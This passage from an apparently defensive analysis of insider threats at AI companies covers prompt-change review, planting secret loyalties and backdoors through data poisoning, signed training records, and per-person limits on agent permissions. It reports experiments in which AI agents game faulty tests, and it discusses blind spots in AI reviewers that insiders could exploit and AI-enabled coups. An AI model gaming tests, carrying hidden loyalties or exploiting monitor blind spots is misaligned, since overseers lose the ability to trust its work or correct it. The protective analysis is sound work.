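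xAI did better a week later, when it said it had spotted two faults in the new Grok 4, according to Fortune (2025). When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme that called it "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the new text, so Willison (2025) could identify the exact line telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis". Outsiders could therefore review the change, as xAI had promised, though the company did not say whether its monitoring team had found the faults.

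xAI was still publishing regularly in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a review of AI companies' practices. Its repository covered Grok's website, the X chatbot and some of the text that xAI adds when other businesses use its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and phone apps, with a log of changes, but not for the version that businesses build into their own products.

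It is less clear whether xAI has kept publishing its prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated tracking page, lists the repository as a year old and its last change as six months old. If that is accurate, xAI either left those prompts unchanged for half a year or, as seems more likely, stopped publishing every change. In 2026 it did release the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including its system prompts, as Willison found.

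There is even less evidence about the promised review. In June 2026, xAI adopted a framework that lists insiders among the threats its security must address (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI promises least privilege, regular access reviews and monitoring of public comments on X, but does not commit to having a second person review prompt changes or to publishing the prompts.

Some later problems were of a different kind. Grok falsely accused Musk in August 2026 and blamed prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a user or a web page as instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). If that explanation was correct, reviewing the system prompt would not have prevented the accusations, although good monitoring could have stopped them sooner.

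### Building the review into the software

A company can enforce the review by taking away every employee's ability to edit the live prompt. Only the deployment system, the software that sends new versions to the servers, keeps that permission. If Dana wanted to add a line, the process would work like this:

1. Dana writes the new prompt and signs it digitally with a personal security key.
2. The system picks a reviewer from another team, who sees the old and new versions side by side and signs the new one.
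3. The system checks that the signatures belong to two different people and match the text exactly.
4. It sends the prompt to the servers and adds it to the public record in the same step.

Changes to the deployment system also need two signatures, or its administrator could remove the rule. Changes to any code that adds text to the prompt need them too, because such code brought back the old instructions in July. The rule should also cover other live settings, such as filters and the sources a search tool may use. Otherwise, an employee who could not add February's line to the prompt could get the same result by blocking the sources directly.

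A reviewer can easily misjudge what a line will do, especially in a long prompt. Platformer mentions one for Claude that ran to 17,000 words and contained many quick fixes. The system should therefore try each new prompt on ordinary questions before release. If May's instruction intruded on a fifth of unrelated answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 test questions would have been

1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 99.9%

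The delay from reviewing each change should be tolerable. The Future of Life Institute counted between one and three published updates for each of five Claude models. Even a company that made ten changes a day and spent ten minutes reviewing each would use less than two hours of reviewers' time a day.

Emergencies need a faster route, since a chatbot may start posting abuse while most of the staff are asleep. One engineer can safely be allowed to restore the last approved prompt or switch the chatbot off, because neither action gives the model new instructions. If the engineer has to add new text alone, it should expire after, say, four hours unless a second person approves it. When it expires, the system would restore the approved version, and the engineer could not renew the change alone. If someone had used this route at 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, the instruction would have lapsed by 7:15. The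 expiry would have limited the harm but not prevented it, because Grok could still have posted many replies by then.

Publishing the approved prompt helps only if the servers are running the same text. An outsider can check this by comparing a fingerprint of the approved prompt with one that each server computes from the instructions it actually gives the model. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Details that vary between conversations, such as the date, need separate fields with strict limits on their contents, or someone could hide an instruction there. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish only the fingerprint and show the text to an auditor. The auditor would also have to inspect the software that computes the fingerprint, because the company could otherwise report the approved fingerprint regardless of what the servers were running.

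Asking the chatbot for its prompt is an unreliable way to learn its instructions. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to reveal them. Willison first treated this as deliberate secrecy, but later added that it might be a display fault. When the model produced a prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4's instructions through a web search.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. This gives someone outside the company a copy to compare with the live version, but that copy cannot reveal a change made several months after the report.

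## Fine-tuning: preventing one person from planting a hidden loyalty

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a reviewer can read a system prompt and spot a line that should not be there. Fine-tuning makes small changes to billions of numbers, and an inspector can seldom tell which training examples caused which changes. A company therefore has to control the training process to stop an insider from planting something in the weights.

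Banerjee and Aarne address this problem in *AI Integrity*. They define integrity as the absence of secret or unauthorized changes to a model, its training data, or the machines that train and run it. RAND's security levels deal with keeping weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for keeping them unaltered.

### What a secret loyalty is and who could plant one

According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a secret loyalty to a person or group has to be intentional and hidden from the people who operate, audit or use the model. Suppose Dana, whose sister has a software firm, wants the model to do more than praise the firm in product comparisons. When a customer asks for help with a call for tenders, a model loyal to the firm might word the requirements so that only the firm's product meets them, though each document would look reasonable by itself.

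Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* does not count a model as secretly loyal if its bad behavior arose by accident, if anyone can inspect its preferences, or if it just obeys whoever is using it. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, but this would not count if, as xAI said, nobody intended it.

Loyalties also vary in breadth. A narrow loyalty makes the model take a fixed action in response to one signal, while a broad one would make it look for ways to help its beneficiary in every conversation. The laboratory examples so far are narrow, and it is still unclear whether current methods can produce broad ones.

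Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign governments the most likely to try to plant a hidden loyalty, and insiders moderately likely. The two groups overlap because intelligence agencies recruit developers' employees. An outsider can plant material on public websites but can't control whether a developer collects it or filters it out, while an insider may know how the filters work. Junior engineers handle the data and the training directly, and attract less attention than executives. The threat of prosecution deters insiders to some extent, although Banerjee and Aarne knew of no case that tested whether US computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through authorised access.

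### Four defences and their readiness

*AI Integrity* recommends four kinds of defence:

- Infrastructure security prevents people from altering models and data without permission. It includes storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that several people must authorise a change to a dataset or the release of a model.
- Data auditing searches for planted examples and records where each example came from.
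- Model auditing tests a model's answers and examines its internal workings, ideally at several stages of training.
- AI control assumes that a compromised model may get through anyway, so it monitors the model in use and limits what it can do.

Banerjee and Aarne call all four "significantly underdeveloped". In an earlier essay, however, Banerjee wrote that companies could already build most of the security measures, such as tamper-proof logs and sign-off by independent teams, though these would slow their work. He thought model auditing and data filtering still needed much more research. A company worried about one dishonest engineer can therefore start with separated roles and signed records.

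These ratings are expert judgements. To get better evidence, Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund exercises in which specialist firms try to plant hidden behaviour in test copies of a company's training systems. The testers would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then get less help in each round, which would show how much protection a company needs.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

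Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testing of a model's answers can miss a narrow loyalty. They also had an AI model screen samples of the training data. It identified planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. At least in that experiment, inspecting the data was more useful than questioning the model.

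A large dataset offers less protection than people once assumed against data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to corrupt the model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, published the largest study of data poisoning to date. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training data that taught each model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase.

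The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, so the planted share fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the effect was about the same. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to plant a certain percentage of the training data.

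When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models, they again found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from bad data more quickly.

These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a secret loyalty. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more complex behaviour or larger models. In one of the experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to plant a narrow loyalty than a simple backdoor, which gives a reviewer more to find. Still, percentage limits look unsafe, because a rule that lets each employee supply up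 to 0.1% of the training data would allow one person to add 1,000 examples to a set of a million.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the planted examples before the defender inspects the data. An insider who can edit the dataset after the inspection removes that advantage. The company therefore has to lock the data before inspecting it, then train on exactly that version.

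### One fine-tuning job in six roles

Suppose Dana wants to fine-tune the company's model on 40,000 examples of good advice about business software. The company could divide the job among six people:

1. Dana, the proposer, writes down what the training should change and what should stay the same. Dana can suggest examples but cannot add them to the dataset.
2. The data owner locks the proposed dataset, checks where the examples came from, filters them and reads a sample. Any correction creates a new locked version, which needs its own check.
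3. A reviewer from another team reads the training code and the reward, which is the score that training teaches the model to raise. A reward that gave extra points for naming one supplier could bias the model even if every example were honest.
4. The operator starts the run on a system that accepts only the approved data and code.
5. An independent evaluator compares the new model with the old one, using questions that Dana has not seen.
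6. The releaser confirms that the earlier steps are complete and that the evaluator tested this exact model, then puts it into service.

The evaluator has to decide whose interests to test for. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders. Evaluators could test for that many names, but Dana's sister's firm would not be among them. A company could ask staff to declare outside interests, as many employers do, and add the firms they name to the tests. Dana might not declare the connection, but comparing supplier recommendations before and after training could still reveal a shift.

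Each person could still do some damage alone.

| Role | What one dishonest person could still do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Request a useful-sounding change that favours the sister's firm | A comparison of the old and new models' recommendations |
| Data owner | Approve biased examples | A second reader and the evaluator's tests |
| Reviewer of code and reward | Approve a biased reward | A second review of randomly chosen jobs |
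| Operator | Misuse control of the machines to change the run | A repeat of the run by someone else |
| Independent evaluator | Report a pass despite bad results | Stored answers that another person can grade |
| Releaser | Try to release a model that failed | Servers that reject a model without a passing record |

The data owner's position is the most sensitive. If that person approves biased examples, the code reviewer and the operator have no reason to notice, and the evaluator may miss the result. The data owner could therefore plant a hidden loyalty alone, even though the process requires six signatures. If a company can add one more check, it should have a second person approve the data. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's advice that several people authorise any change to a dataset.

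The company also needs these controls when it trains the filters and monitors that check its main model. Otherwise, an insider might leave the main model alone and weaken the system meant to catch its mistakes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 planted examples were enough to create a hidden weakness in a safety filter.

### What a signed record can prove

The six people need a way to show that they all worked on the same job. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a signed record of each training run, covering its data, code, settings, software, machines, times, logs and output. A fingerprint identifies each file. The table shows a simplified record for Dana's job, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

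| Item | Fingerprint | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 04BE | Previous releaser |
| Locked dataset | 7F3A | Data owner |
| Code, reward and settings | 91C2 | Reviewer |
| New weights | C8D1 | Training system |
| Weights tested | C8D1 | Evaluator |
| Weights approved for release | C8D1 | Releaser |

Before loading the model, each server computes the fingerprint of the weights it received and compares it with the fingerprint of the tested version. If someone replaced the file after the tests, the two would differ and the server would refuse to load it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper, recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

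Tan and colleagues propose enforcing the record with a gate that admits a model, holds it for inspection, or blocks it. Their position paper describes how they would test the gate but reports no results.

The weakest part of the record is the link between the inputs and the new weights. The fingerprints show that the dataset and the weights have not changed since someone signed them, but they do not prove that the weights were trained on that dataset. An operator with full control of the machines could train on something else and enter the approved dataset's fingerprint. The table therefore lists the training system as the signer of the new weights, and somebody other than the operator should administer that system.

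A second person could also check the run by repeating some or all of it. If the company saves the model at twenty points, the checker can start from one of them and repeat a twentieth of the training. If someone altered only one part, repeating four parts chosen at random would include the altered part only 20% of the time. Repeating the whole run would include every part but double the computing cost, which a company can accept more easily for a short fine-tuning job than for a model's original training.

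Training on modern hardware is not fully repeatable, so even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. A checker has to allow for small differences, and Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making runs replicable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses mathematical proofs of which data a run used, which would reduce the need to trust the operator.

A perfect record can also describe a bad dataset, because every fingerprint will match even if the data owner signs biased examples. Société Générale's checkers missed this difference between form and substance. But investigators could use the record to find out who approved the examples and which other models had trained on them.

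### A trusted maintainer: XZ Utils

Assigning a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is honest, and a patient attacker can earn the job. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many versions of the Linux operating system include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements in October 2021. Lasse Collin, who maintained the tool as a hobby, was struggling to keep up. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about the delays and pressed him to share control.

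By the end of 2022, Tan could add code directly. According to The Intercept (2024), Tan no longer needed anyone's approval as co-maintainer. In February 2024, Tan released a version with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux machines. The published package contained a file that was missing from the public source code, so people who reviewed only the source would not have seen the whole backdoor. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the backdoor and announced it on 29 March, before it had reached most stable systems.

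Tan did two years of good work, but that was poor evidence of Tan's intentions. An AI company should therefore keep reviewing changes from even its most trusted engineers, and treat pressure to bypass a slow reviewer as a warning sign. Unlike Collin, who didn't know Tan's identity, the company knows who its employees are, but a foreign agency could still recruit one of them or get its own agent hired.

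Random assignment makes it harder to profit from a long friendship. If Dana has won over two of twelve qualified reviewers, one of them will get a given job 17% of the time. But suppose Dana can withdraw the proposal and submit it again for a new draw. The chance of getting a friendly reviewer within six draws is

1 − (10/12)⁶ ≈ 67%

A proposal that comes back should go to the same reviewer, and the record should show the withdrawal.

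Rotating reviewers is more complicated, because it creates openings like the change of maintainer that let the attacker into XZ Utils. A company can reduce the risk by choosing successors itself, rather than letting a proposer or an overworked reviewer nominate one, and by having an experienced reviewer recheck the newcomer's first approvals. Rotation would then interrupt long relationships without giving a newcomer sole control.

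### Can reviewers keep up?

Reading a million training examples at one a minute would take a person about eight years of full-time work. Suppose 250 of the million are planted. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 2.5 planted examples on average, and there is a 92% chance that it would contain at least one. If the reader recognises only one planted example in ten, the chance of catching any falls to about 22%.

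A filter lets reviewers find more planted examples with the same effort. If it flags 99.9% of planted examples and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will select about 10,250 examples, which one person could read in just over four weeks.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could still get enough material past a filter that removes 99.9% of it by planting a thousand times as much. That would be only about 0.0003% of a very large model's training data, and planting it may be feasible on the public internet. Inside a company, the 250,000 examples needed should stand out if they come from one employee and the record shows who added what. Some planted data also look innocent even to an AI judge told exactly what to look for. The company therefore has to limit who can add data, as well as check what they add. It can test the filter by inserting known bad examples and checking that the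 filter removes them before training.

A second difficulty is that AI models now write much of the data and code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each synthetic example and taking particular care with data from the model the company is training. The record should also name the person who requested the data. If Dana tells an agent to write the 40,000 examples, the company should treat them as Dana's work, and neither Dana nor any agent Dana directs should approve them. A model from another developer could help screen the examples, since it is unlikely to have the same loyalty.

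Banerjee expects insiders to use AI systems as researchers to plant hidden loyalties, so he would monitor the instructions that people give those systems. An insider has to explain the goal fairly clearly, and a human's messages should be easier to check than the work of a very capable AI. That seems right as long as the log of instructions is complete and the insider cannot edit it. An insider could still split a request into parts that look harmless, so the company would also need the controls on data and release.

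A small team may not have six people to spare. Roles are assigned for each job, so an engineer can propose one job and evaluate another, as in Nash and Poland's dynamic separation. Three people can cover a job if one proposes it, another approves the data, code and reward, a third tests and releases the model, and software takes the operator's place. This arrangement is weaker because the third person judges their own test before release, and a team of three will find it hard to avoid trading favours. An outside evaluator would help with both problems.

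Most experiments don't need all six roles. Researchers can train and discard small test models freely if nobody else uses them. The full process should begin when a model is about to serve customers, run the company's agents or produce training data for another model. The system should still record every run automatically from the start, because the team won't know which model it will later want to release.

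## Agent permissions: one employee directing many AI agents

In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging the company's offices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about 30 September staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

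They also say he used AI to prepare. Reuters reported that, according to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and learn which of them were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) also describes an allegation that he asked a productivity tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

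No court has tested these claims. Alfozan faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, punishable by up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported that month that prosecutors had not said what he wanted the recordings for. Prosecutors did say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks away from citizenship. On 24 November a judge granted him $1m bail, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected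 that this presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Whatever the court decides, the alleged searches illustrate how such a tool can let an employee get information without asking someone who might question the request. An engineer who wanted to know an executive's travel plans might otherwise have had to ask an assistant or a colleague, who could have wondered why.

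### Code that was once too dense to search

Broad access becomes more dangerous when software can search everything an employee can open. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said the company stored most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's density and complexity may have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

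Suppose a repository holds a million files and a person can skim 30 an hour. One person would need more than 18 working years to get through them all. A hundred agents that each read a file every ten seconds would finish in about 28 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company should reconsider permissions it granted when nobody could make full use of them.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor any model weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and another said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security. The sources were anonymous, and some had left the company and may not know its current practice. But OpenAI largely did not address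 their account of how widely staff could read the shared repository, and instead disputed how much it reveals.

Someone who takes over an employee's account can also act through that employee's agent. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the shared repository through an employee's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. Plumb concludes that security teams should distinguish between what an agent can read and what it can change or merge into the company's code. For example, an agent that summarises code for Dana, the invented engineer, doesn't need permission to change it.

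### Ten colleagues and ten agents

Segregation of duties relied on the fact that a large task needs many people, any of whom may refuse to help. If each of ten colleagues had a 20% chance of refusing or reporting a harmful scheme, the chance that all ten would go along with it was

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

An employee who can give work to agents no longer has to persuade colleagues to do it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an agent may decline. But if one agent accepts a request, others that run on the same model probably will too, which makes ten agents a weaker check than ten colleagues. And unless the company has set up a way for agents to report harmful requests, only the employee will know that an agent refused, and can reword the request and try again.

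Agents also work when nobody is watching. Fifty of them running from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. would work 700 hours, more than 17 weeks of full-time work, before Dana's colleagues return.

### Counting people instead of accounts

Suppose Dana's company requires a second approval before anyone exports a model from protected storage. Dana starts agent-31 to test the newest model and tells it to request an export to a faster machine elsewhere. Dana has also started agent-58 to clear the team's pending requests. Agent-58 finds the export request, checks that the form is complete and approves it.

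| Step | Account | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Request the export | agent-31 | Dana |
| Approve the export | agent-58 | Dana |

The software checks that the two account names differ and releases the model. Dana might have planned this, or might have been a busy engineer who forgot what was in the queue. Either way, only one person was involved, so the four-eyes principle has failed.

To fix this, the software has to trace every account back to a person. Let *r*(*x*) be the person responsible for *x*:

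- if *x* is a person, *r*(*x*) = *x*;
- if *x* is an agent, *r*(*x*) = *r*(whoever or whatever started *x*).

If agent-31 starts agent-77, which starts agent-90, the second line applies three times and *r*(agent-90) is still Dana. An approval counts only if *r*(approver) differs from *r*(requester). The export in the table involves two accounts but one responsible person, so the software should refuse it. Any control that requires two people must involve two different values of *r*, however many agents take part.

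Nash and Poland's dynamic separation needs only a small change to work this way. The label on each request records the responsible person's name even when an agent did the work, and blocks all of that person's agents from the remaining steps. Dana and Dana's agents can still review an export that someone else requests tomorrow.

A person can also direct an agent without starting it. Suppose a colleague, Tomas, starts a review agent, but Dana can edit its system prompt. Dana could add a line telling it to approve exports to a particular machine. The company should therefore record, for each agent, the set *R* of everyone who started it, gave it instructions for the task or can change its standing instructions. The approval counts only if the requesting agent's *R* and the review agent's *R* have nobody in common. Here the requesting agent has *R* = {Dana} and the review agent has *R* = {Tomas,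 Dana}, so the approval does not count.

Even two separate sets are not enough for the most dangerous actions. If Tomas's agent approves requests overnight, the record lists two responsible people even though Tomas has read none of the requests. For exporting weights, changing permissions or accessing unsafe models, Tomas should have to read the request and confirm it with a physical security key that no agent can operate. For a routine code change, his agent's approval may be enough if he is accountable for its mistakes.

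The rule does not stop two people who collude, or one who borrows a colleague's login, as may have happened at PNB. It also makes the register that links agents to people as sensitive as Clark and Wilson's list of permissions. Anyone who could edit the register alone could reassign agent-58 to Tomas, so changes to it should also require two people.

### Credentials, limits and logs

Agents do most of their work without asking for approval, so the company has to limit what they can reach as well as count approvals. The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use the employee's login, but it can then open everything the employee can, and the logs do not show whether the employee or the agent took an action.

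A safer system gives each agent its own credential for each task. What the credential opens is the overlap of three lists:

what the user may do ∩ what this kind of agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Dana, an employee, may read several sets of test questions, query the internal models and edit the public product's instructions. A testing agent may read questions and query models, but never edit instructions. Today's task needs 1,000 questions and one model, so the agent gets access to only those for, say, four hours, after which its credential expires. If the agent starts helpers, they can receive only permissions it already has.

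The first list in the overlap prevents employees from using an agent to get around their own restrictions. Suppose an internal search tool can read all of the company's documents and draws on all of them to answer any employee. An engineer who cannot open the executives' travel folder could then ask the tool what is in it. The tool should search only what that engineer can open. This would not help if the company had left the folder open to all staff, so the company has to narrow employees' permissions as well as their agents'. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who also concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

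A credential that works for too many models can let unauthorised people use a restricted one, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. The key that contractors had obtained to Anthropic's other models also worked for this one. An earlier expiry date would have shortened the misuse, but people who have found a way to get one key may be able to get another. A key limited to the models the contractors needed would have kept the group out of Mythos Preview from the first day.

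Limits on the number of agents, spending and data should apply to all of one employee's agents combined. If each agent may send out 20 gigabytes a day, fifty agents could send out a 2-terabyte model in two days. If the 20-gigabyte limit covered all fifty together, it would take 100 days. An employee who normally runs five agents should also need a colleague's approval to start two hundred. Some researchers have good reasons to run that many, and the company can raise their limit for the length of an experiment.

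The logs should record the person, the chain of agents, the instruction, the credential and each action, in storage where neither Dana nor Dana's agents can change an entry. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors could describe the alleged searches, so someone must have had evidence of them. According to the Justice Department, though, staff learned of the recorder when they found it behind the television. A log prevents little unless somebody checks it for odd requests while there is still time to act. It also covers only the company's own tools, and the FBI says that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot as well (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

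### A separate approval for models without safeguards

An employee who runs agents on a helpful-only model removes the chance that one of them will refuse a harmful instruction. Permission to run agents should therefore not include permission to run them on every model the company has.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal model that may need stricter security than the public product. Besides helpful-only versions, they include "model organisms", which researchers train to deceive or cheat in order to study that behaviour, and versions that a company fine-tunes on dangerous material to find out how much harm a model could do. Others refuse fewer requests because they are meant for vetted specialists, such as network defenders. Models that monitor other models also belong on the list, since an insider who weakened one could hide a good deal.

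A company cannot restrict models it has lost track of. Small teams may make variants of a released model for their own research, and these might never be evaluated because nobody plans to release them. The essay therefore proposes an inventory of all internal models and an automated process to decide which ones need full testing. The assessment would cover what each model can do, which systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it and how it differs from the model it came from.

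OpenAI's safety framework requires extra protection during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company releases them. The essay objects that the details are vague, and that a model below that level could still be riskier than the public one. A helpful-only copy of the public model is one example.

Anthropic lets vetted customer organisations apply for exemptions from particular filters, monitors how they use them, and can switch the filters back on if it suspects misuse. Exemptions for employees could work the same way. Someone outside Dana's team would approve a named model for a stated purpose and period, and only the agents listed in the request could use it. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to internal systems based on need, with one internal body to supervise the decisions and a team to enforce them.

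These requests should be rare enough for people to read. Most of what agents produce is ordinary code, and there is far too much of it for people to read.

### AI as the checker

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change at any hour. It has no bonus that depends on the product launch and no manager to fear, so it avoids two of the reasons human approvers give in. It also has weaknesses, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) helped clarify some of them.

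Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads among them. Most agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade getting around the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In the team versions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, usually labeled to show whether each submission had been accepted.

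| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94% is too large to dismiss. Differences between the agents cannot explain it, because Vaid chose what most of them saw.

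The results are encouraging for the use of AI reviewers to detect cheating. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the agents whose work it judged. But rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from imitating it, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid offers two explanations. The cheat gave agents a method that worked where honest code had failed, and the "accepted" label served as a kind of permission. An experiment with lone agents and an empty record directly supports the second. When the researchers added one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

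In larger groups, Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings helped if they came early. In a separate experiment with small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after two warnings. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated.

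This means that one accepted violation might have the same effect as many instructions from an insider. Dana could get one improper shortcut into a shared record, and colleagues' agents might repeat it without an order from Dana. A log of Dana's instructions would not include the later violations, so the company also has to check what the agents did. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

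The experiments cover one narrow kind of cheating, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the results don't show that one developer's models are less prone to cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. No experiment tested whether an AI reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing other approvals. Until someone tests this, a company would be wise to hide earlier verdicts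 from its reviewers.

### Copies that share a mistake

A company might hope to make up for an unreliable AI reviewer by running several. Suppose that a reviewer misses 5% of harmful changes. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, all three would miss the same change only

0.05³ = 0.0125%

of the time, or once in 8,000. Now suppose that the three are copies of one model, and that 4% of harmful changes are of a kind that the model never recognises. Every copy misses those, so the combined rate stays at about 4%, more than 300 times higher than the independent figure. Extra copies correct random slips, such as overlooking a line in a long file, but leave a shared blind spot untouched.

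A reviewing model's blind spot is also more useful to an insider than a colleague's occasional lapse, because the model will keep missing the same kind of problem. Someone with private access to the model could test in advance which changes it would approve. The company should log such trial runs and restrict who can see or edit the reviewer's instructions. A model from another developer may have different blind spots, although models trained on similar text may share some. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of a related danger, that models might collude if a company uses AI to decide which of its internal models need closer testing.

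An AI reviewer should therefore be able to block a change, but its approval should not count as one of the two required from humans. Even if the security team runs the reviewer, so that a different person is formally responsible for it, nobody on that team has read the change. People should read any change that affects model weights, permissions, logs or the reviewer.

This doesn't have to take many people. Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 changes a day and 1% of them are in those sensitive areas. Reading those 20 changes at 15 minutes each takes a person five hours. Rechecking a random 2% of the rest, about 40 changes at ten minutes each, takes nearly seven more. Two full-time reviewers could do most of this work. The company can use the random sample to estimate how often its AI reviewer is wrong, which it could not do with another copy of the same model.

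## Executives who can override the controls

The chief executive of Dana's company, unlike Dana, can dismiss a reviewer who turns down a request. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the most dangerous insiders are the people at the top. Heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials might use AI to seize control of a country, and they already have authority over many of the people who would have to stop them.

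### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do so too. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove the need to persuade them, much as AI agents let an employee act without accomplices.

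Forethought identifies three risk factors:

- Open loyalty to a leader means that an institution builds its AI systems to obey one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. If their training does not settle what to do when an order is illegal, they may carry it out.
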